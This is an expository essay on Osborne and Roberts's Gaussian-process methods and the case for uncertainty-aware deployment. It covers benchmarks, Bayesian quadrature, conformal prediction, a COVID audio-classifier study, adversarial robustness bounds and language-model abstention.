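### The benchmark results

Osborne's thesis reports tests on 14 standard functions and two families of randomly generated ones. Each search had ten trials per input dimension. Garnett made ten versions of each standard function by randomly shifting the search region, so that no method could land on the minimum by luck. A score of 0 means no progress from the first trial, and 1 means finding the true minimum. The competing methods were EGO, DIRECT (which repeatedly divides the region into smaller rectangles) and a method based on radial basis functions.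 The last column of this table leaves out three problems that are versions of Shekel's function.

| Method | Mean score, all 16 problems | Mean score without Shekel's function |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, one-step, no periodic term | 0.705 | 0.735 |
| EGO | 0.610 | 0.711 |
| DIRECT | 0.604 | 0.722 |
| Radial basis functions | 0.593 | 0.707 |

Most of the lead comes from the three problems based on Shekel's function, where the Gaussian process scored between 0.49 and 0.65 and no competitor exceeded 0.22. On the other 13 problems, the methods scored similarly. Osborne reports that the new method came first or tied on 13 of the 16 problems, but that count uses the best version of the method for each problem. The one-step version in the table came first or tied on nine.

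The choice of kernel could affect the score more than the choice of method. Adding a periodic term to the kernel raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93 on Rastrigin's function, which has regularly spaced dips, but lowered it from 0.44 to 0.35 on Shubert's function. Two-step lookahead helped on three of the four problems where Osborne reports it, in one case raising the score from 0.80 to 0.99. However, these tests used only two shifted versions of each problem.

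Extra computation is worthwhile only if each trial uses a lot of time, money or data. One experiment searched for the five of 50 British weather stations that best predict the daily maximum temperature at all 50. Fitting the model with 1,000 hyperparameter settings and scoring 40,000 candidates took about two minutes. There are 2,118,760 possible sets of stations, but each trial used 28 days of recorded data, so 50 years of records allowed only about 650 trials. Over ten test years, the sets found by this trial-and-error search had an average error of 2.70 °C, about 8% lower than the 2.94 °C for the best of a series of randomly tried sets. Sets chosen by mutual information, a measure of how much some readings reveal about others, had an average error of 3.03 °C. (The thesis gives 2.83 °C for mutual information, which does not match its own yearly figures.)

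### Bayesian quadrature

Monte Carlo is the common way to estimate the integral that averages over hyperparameters. It evaluates the integrand at random points and takes the average. Roberts and colleagues object that this ignores where the points are. If two of three points coincide, that location gets two thirds of the weight, although the second evaluation there added no information.

Bayesian quadrature instead treats the value of the integral as an unknown quantity and models the integrand with a Gaussian process. Suppose we want ∫ f(θ) p(θ) dθ and have computed f at n points. With a prior mean of zero, the integral has a Gaussian posterior with

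mean: zᵀ K⁻¹ f

variance: ∬ k(θ, θ′) p(θ) p(θ′) dθ dθ′ − zᵀ K⁻¹ z

Here f is the column of computed values, K is their covariance matrix, and zᵢ = ∫ k(θ, θᵢ) p(θ) dθ is the covariance between the integral and the i-th value. For example, let p be the standard normal density and k the squared exponential kernel with h = 1 and λ = √2. Before any evaluation, the variance of the integral is 0.58. Evaluating the integrand at θ = 0 reduces it to 0.08, but evaluating at θ = 2 instead reduces it only to 0.51. A second evaluation at θ = 0 would not reduce the variance further. Choosing where to evaluate the integrand is therefore another case of active data selection.

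Osborne built a sampling method on this principle and tested it on artificial integrals with known answers, allowing each method seven samples in its final estimate. His method's average error was 48%, compared with 121% for a standard Monte Carlo method and 113% for a single best fit. On real data, its error was lower than the single best fit's for one set of wind speeds (0.066 against 0.075), higher for another (0.118 against 0.110), and the same for air temperature. The Gaussian process for the integrand has its own hyperparameters, so some of the original difficulty remains.

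### Many inputs, and inputs that are not numbers

Bayesian optimisation becomes harder as the number of inputs grows, because most of the space is far from any trial. Suppose every input runs from 0 to 1 and the kernel is a squared exponential with λ = 0.5. The average squared distance between two random points is d/6, where d is the number of inputs. At that distance the correlation is 0.26 for two inputs, but about 0.000002 for 20. Nearly every untried point then has the same mean and standard deviation as before the search began, so the scores can't guide the next trial. A longer length-scale would help, but only if the function varies that slowly.

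Choices between categories make this worse. Someone designing a neural network may have to pick a type of operation as well as a learning rate. The usual workaround, one-hot encoding, gives every option its own input of 0 or 1, so five choices with three options each add 15 dimensions. *Bayesian Optimisation over Multiple Continuous and Categorical Inputs* (Ru, Alvi and colleagues, 2019), co-authored by Osborne and Roberts, describes a method that avoids the extra dimensions. A bandit algorithm first picks the categories, favouring options that have done well in earlier rounds, and a Gaussian process then picks the numerical inputs.

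The Gaussian process still learns from trials in other categories, through the kernel

k = (1 − w)(k₁ + k₂) + w k₁k₂

Here k₁ is the fraction of categories that two trials share, k₂ is a Matérn kernel on the numerical inputs, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. With w = 0.5 and k₂ = 0.9, two trials have a correlation of 0.72 if they share two of three categories and 0.30 if they share none. The product k₁k₂ alone would give 0.60 and 0, so early trials that share no categories would give no information about each other.

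Ru and colleagues first compared this model's predictions with those of a one-hot model, using a score that takes the error bars into account. Their model did better on five of six artificial functions, scoring 167 against −81 on one of them, and worse on the sixth, scoring −69 against −60. In searches of 200 rounds, their method beat the alternatives on almost all problems, including a network design task with 22 numerical inputs and 243 combinations of categories. TPE, an older method based on density estimates, did relatively well with only 15 or 16 combinations but clearly worse with 60 or more.

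In this method, the model's uncertainty guides only the numerical part of the decision, because the bandit uses only past results, not the error bars. The bandit's theoretical guarantee is weak at this budget. For one category with N options over T rounds, the total shortfall compared with always choosing the best option is at most 2.63√(TN ln N). With 17 options and 200 rounds, as in the largest artificial test, that limit is 258, but the shortfall could never exceed 200 anyway because rewards lie between 0 and 1.

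## Roberts's case for uncertainty-aware deployment, and how well it holds

Roberts's University of Oxford profile gives his aim as "robust, reliable and uncertainty-aware solutions for real-world applications". He has made similar points in public for more than a decade, mostly in short remarks. None of them amounts to a full argument about when a model is safe to use, but together with his papers they suggest one.

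### What Roberts has said in public

In the 2012 draft of their tutorial, Roberts and colleagues warned that analysts who ignore uncertainty "risk false analysis, decision making and forecasting". Roberts discussed false analysis again in *Honesty is key to machine learning's future*, a Risk.net interview from his time as director of the Oxford-Man Institute (2015 to 2021). He compared investors who see order in random data with ancient astrologers who saw lions and bears among the stars, and said that algorithms are even better than people at finding "weird and wonderful things" in numbers. This is overfitting, in which a model learns accidental patterns that will not recur. For example, if an analyst tests 1,000 useless trading rules on past prices, about 50 will pass a test with a 5% false-positive rate. The interview's subtitle, which the editor wrote, describes models that will "gracefully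 admit defeat".

Roberts also spoke to Somerville College's City Group some time before 2020. He complained that developers don't always test AI scientifically for rare cases, failures and cultural mistakes, and said "you cannot just release algorithms into the wild". He added that algorithms have no built-in concept of fairness, so people have to define it mathematically. An online list of his publications, *Stephen J. Roberts*, includes several papers on this from 2018 and 2019. A lender might require, for instance, that the average predicted chance of repayment be the same for two groups. That requirement can be tested, but somebody still has to decide whether equal averages are fair, and error bars don't help with that.

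*Explaining AI Explainability* is an undated interview with Roberts on the website of Mind Foundry, the company he co-founded, which has a commercial interest in persuading customers that AI can be trusted. He argues that transparency has to cover the model, the data and the inference, and that a deployed system breaks if any of the three is missing. He distinguishes an interpretable model, whose workings people can inspect, from an explainable one, which gives them an intuitive grasp of why something happens. He says that most current models are not explainable, and that he himself struggles to make sense of a neural network's weights. He does not discuss uncertainty.

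Roberts does not appear to have published any view on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. His publication list has at least 262 papers, mostly with technical titles. His comments on society concern bias, inequality and the speed of change. The Mind Foundry interview opens with a remark about risk to humanity, but the company wrote that introduction. Osborne's opinions on the subject are not evidence of Roberts's.

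### The argument in steps

Roberts has not set out the case for uncertainty-aware deployment as a formal argument, but it could run as follows:

1. Any model used in the real world will sometimes be wrong.
2. A model that estimates its own uncertainty can show which predictions are most likely to be wrong.
3. In those cases the system can abstain, ask for more data or pass the decision to a person.
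4. It will therefore make fewer costly mistakes than a system that acts on every prediction.

In *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, Simeone (2026) treats abstaining as one more action, with its own loss. Suppose a wrong decision has a loss of 10 units, and referring a case to a person, who always gets it right, has a loss of 1. The system should then refer every case with more than a 10% chance of error. If 800 cases have a 2% chance of error and 200 have a 20% chance, acting on all of them gives an expected loss of 560 units. Referring the 200 harder cases reduces it to 360.

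The whole saving depends on the second step. A model that puts the chance of error at 2% in every case refers nobody, and the cost is 560 again. A model that puts it at 5.6% in every case is perfectly calibrated, since on average 56 of its 1,000 predictions will be wrong, but it also refers nobody and leaves the cost at 560. To be useful for deferral, a model has to be calibrated and able to tell hard cases from easy ones.

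More data reduces only epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. If two patients with identical records can have different illnesses, some uncertainty, called aleatoric, will remain however many records the model learns from. Telling the patients apart might require a different test, which the model can suggest only if somebody has included it among the model's options.

### When the model is wrong or the data change

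Model misspecification can make a Bayesian model overconfident, and the second step would then fail. No coverage figures were reported for the tide test, so it could not have revealed this problem.

A change in the data after training can be just as harmful. If a new input is far from all earlier ones, a Gaussian process's error bars widen towards the prior, and the system can refer the case. Gaussian processes work badly, however, when the inputs look familiar but their relation to the output has changed.

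Suppose a model assumes that a quantity is constant, with prior variance 1, and each reading has noise variance 0.1. After 10 readings the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 0.20, and after 1,000 readings it is plus or minus 0.02. If the quantity then jumps by 1, neither interval contains the new value. The first estimate is wrong by about 10 standard deviations and the second by about 100. The extra readings before the jump made the model more confident without making its estimate of the new value more accurate.

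Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, explain why a model can't easily fix this by itself. Even a classifier that has learned its training data perfectly cannot measure how far new data differ from them without correctly labelled examples of the new data. Trivedi and Nord (2025), in *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification*, warn that Bayesian posteriors can be brittle when the model is wrong. One remedy they mention is tempering, which gives the data less weight than Bayes' rule would. If each of the 10 readings counted as half a reading, the interval would widen to plus or minus 0.27, still far too narrow to include the jump.

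A defender of the Bayesian approach can reply that the model should have allowed for jumps. The tutorial's changepoint and sensor-fault models do this, and they work well for the changes an analyst has thought of. But analysts can overlook something important, as astronomers did with the observing times in the Alpha Centauri B case.

Another safeguard is to keep checking coverage after deployment. If a model's 95% intervals contain only 80 of the last 100 outcomes, something is probably wrong. This works for tide predictions, where the outcome arrives within minutes. But a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and by then will have used the model for thousands more decisions.

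### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adjusts the intervals of any model, Bayesian or not, without assuming that the model is right. To build 90% intervals, an analyst might take 99 cases that the model has not seen, record the size of the error in each and sort the errors. The 90th smallest becomes the half-width of every new interval. If a new case is like the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The error therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the interval contains the true value.

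The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the cases is equally probable. Time series often violate it. In the earlier example, if the analyst had collected the 99 errors before the jump, the conformal interval would miss the new value too.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases, which Simeone notes is weaker than coverage for each observation. Suppose nine tenths of patients are easy to diagnose and the intervals cover 98% of them, while for the remaining tenth they cover only 18%. Overall coverage is exactly 90%, but the intervals are usually wrong for the patients whom a doctor most needs to see. Trivedi and Nord add that conformal prediction can't separate reducible uncertainty from the rest, so it gives little guidance on whether to collect more data. Conformal prediction is a good check on a Bayesian model's average coverage, but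 it can't replace a model that can identify the hard cases.

### The COVID-19 audio study

Roberts was one of three joint senior authors of a study that tested these ideas on a medical problem. By July 2022, 93 papers had reported evidence that AI could detect COVID-19 from the sound of someone's voice, breathing or cough, and 44 of them claimed scores above 0.90. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) collected recordings from 67,842 people in England for the study, *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*. Of these people, 23,514 had tested positive by PCR.

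They scored the classifiers by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen infected person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen uninfected one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They first split the participants at random into training and test groups, as most earlier studies had done. They then used a matched test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, with equal numbers of infected and uninfected people in every combination of age band, gender, symptoms and recruitment channel. The table shows the results for recordings of a spoken sentence.

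| Classifier | Random split | Matched test set |
|---|---|---|
| Audio transformer | 0.846 | 0.619 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.834 | 0.623 |
| Support vector machine | 0.796 | 0.596 |

The classifiers in the two columns had different training sets, but that explains little of the drop. With the same training set, the transformer scored 0.800 on an unmatched test set and 0.619 on the matched one. Training it on matched data raised the matched score only to 0.635.

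The main cause was that most participants were recruited through the national testing service, which mainly tested people with symptoms. Symptoms and infection were therefore far more strongly correlated in the study (0.66) than they would be in the general population (about 0.15). Knowing only whether a participant had any symptoms was enough to score 0.85, as high as the best audio classifier. A recording can reveal a cough or a blocked nose, so the classifiers could score well without detecting anything specific to COVID-19. In a simulated general population, a simple model using symptoms and demographics scored 0.757 and the audio classifier scored 0.733.

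The Bayesian neural network is the most relevant classifier for Roberts's case. It makes each prediction many times with random parts of the network switched off, and uses disagreement between the runs as its measure of uncertainty. On the random split, accuracy rose with certainty, as the argument for deferral requires, from 77% over all participants to 93% over the fifth with the most certain predictions. On the matched data, accuracy did not rise with certainty in this way. A developer who had checked the network only on a random split would have wrongly concluded that its uncertainty was a reliable guide to when it should defer.

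This does not count against Gaussian processes in particular, since the study did not use them, and switching off parts of a network only roughly approximates Bayesian inference. But better inference would probably not have helped much, because the problem was how people entered the dataset. Biased recruitment can mislead any model trained on the data, and a test set with the same bias will hide the problem.

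Coppock and colleagues recommend recording how a study recruited its participants, controlling for the resulting bias, and measuring what a classifier adds to simpler methods. They also recommend weighing the harm done by each kind of error, which can determine whether a test is worth using. For example, suppose a test detects 65% of infections and correctly clears 80% of uninfected people, 2% of the population is infected, and each detected case prevents one further infection. If isolating a person does as much harm as 0.2 infections, 1,000 tests do net harm equal to about 29 infections. If isolation does a tenth of that harm, the same tests have a net benefit equal to preventing about 9 infections. The study, whose result was negative, is a good example of the testing that Roberts called for at Somerville.

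### Guarantees against small changes to the input

Even a model trained on good data may change its decision when somebody slightly alters the input. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (Patanè, Blaas et al., 2021; published in a journal in 2022), which Roberts co-authored, shows how to calculate the worst effect of such an alteration. The analyst chooses a region around an input, such as every version of an image in which no pixel changes by more than a set amount. The algorithm then bounds the lowest and highest predictions that the Gaussian process makes anywhere in that region.

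It starts by bounding the posterior mean m and variance v over the region. In one common form of two-class model, the probability of the first class is Φ(m/√(1 + v)), where Φ is again the area under the standard bell curve. If m lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and v between 0.2 and 1, the probability must lie between Φ(0.5/√2) = 0.64 and Φ(1.5/√1.2) = 0.91. Because this range is entirely above 0.5, no alteration within the region can change the decision. If m could be as low as −0.1, the lower bound would be 0.46, and the bounds would not show whether the decision could change. The algorithm would then split the region in two, bound each part separately, and repeat this until the bounds are as tight as the analyst requires.

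In the worst case, the method's computing time grows exponentially with the number of inputs and, for problems with more than two classes, with the number of classes. Halving a region once along every input gives 2,048 parts for the 11 features in the paper's spam filter, but about 10⁵⁹ for a small image of 14 by 14 pixels. The image tests for two-class problems therefore altered only selected patches. The method is much faster for regression because it has to bound only the mean.

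The guarantees can reveal weaknesses that simulated attacks miss. On two of four test inputs, a standard attack failed to change the decision even though another alteration would have changed it. Patanè and colleagues also found that a more accurate approximation to the posterior made the models more robust, by a factor of about five on two of the four datasets. This supports Roberts's emphasis on careful inference. But the guarantee is only that the decision will stay the same, and a model that has learned a false pattern from biased data can be wrong throughout the region.

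An attacker may also tamper with the training data or the model itself, and then the model's stated uncertainty can't be trusted either. According to the Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on AI Threat Detection*, the programme, which lists Roberts as a director, aims to develop a tool that continuously monitors AI systems for signs of compromise, and a database of attacks and responses for testing such tools.

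### Robustness as an alternative to uncertainty

Detavernier and De Bock study another kind of robustness, in which the model changes and the input stays the same. For each prediction, they calculate how far the model's probabilities could shift before the predicted class changed. This does not require estimating how wrong the model is, which helps when the data may have changed.

One of their measures depends on the gap between the joint probabilities of the two most likely classes. A class's joint probability is the probability of seeing both that class and the particular features. Suppose a patient's features have joint probabilities of 0.008 with one illness and 0.002 with another. The model's confidence in the first illness is 80%, and the gap is 0.006. For a patient with a much rarer set of features, the joint probabilities might be 0.00008 and 0.00002. Confidence is still 80%, so it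 doesn't distinguish the two patients, but the gap is 100 times smaller, and a much smaller error in the model could reverse the diagnosis.

Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness and uncertainty*, compared uncertainty and robustness measures on 14 datasets by rejecting the least reliable predictions first and tracking the accuracy of the rest. A standard uncertainty measure beat both robustness measures on eight datasets, and at least one robustness measure beat it on the other six. Combining the two usually gave the best result or came close. In their 2026 paper, they found that robustness could also do better than uncertainty when the test data differed from the training data. They used simple classifiers rather than Gaussian processes, but the results suggest that a system should not rely on uncertainty alone to decide what to refer to a person.

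### Language models that guess

Abstention is also a practical problem for language models, because many people ask them for facts. One way to test it is to count how often a model guesses instead of abstaining on questions it can't answer correctly.

This rate measures abstention, not calibration. A model that refused every question would score a perfect 0%. A model that answered every question and gave an accurate probability for each answer would score 100%, even though a user could safely use those probabilities to decide which answers to check. The rate also leaves out how often a model declines questions it would have answered correctly. In a system that refers declined questions to a person, each of these adds to that person's workload.
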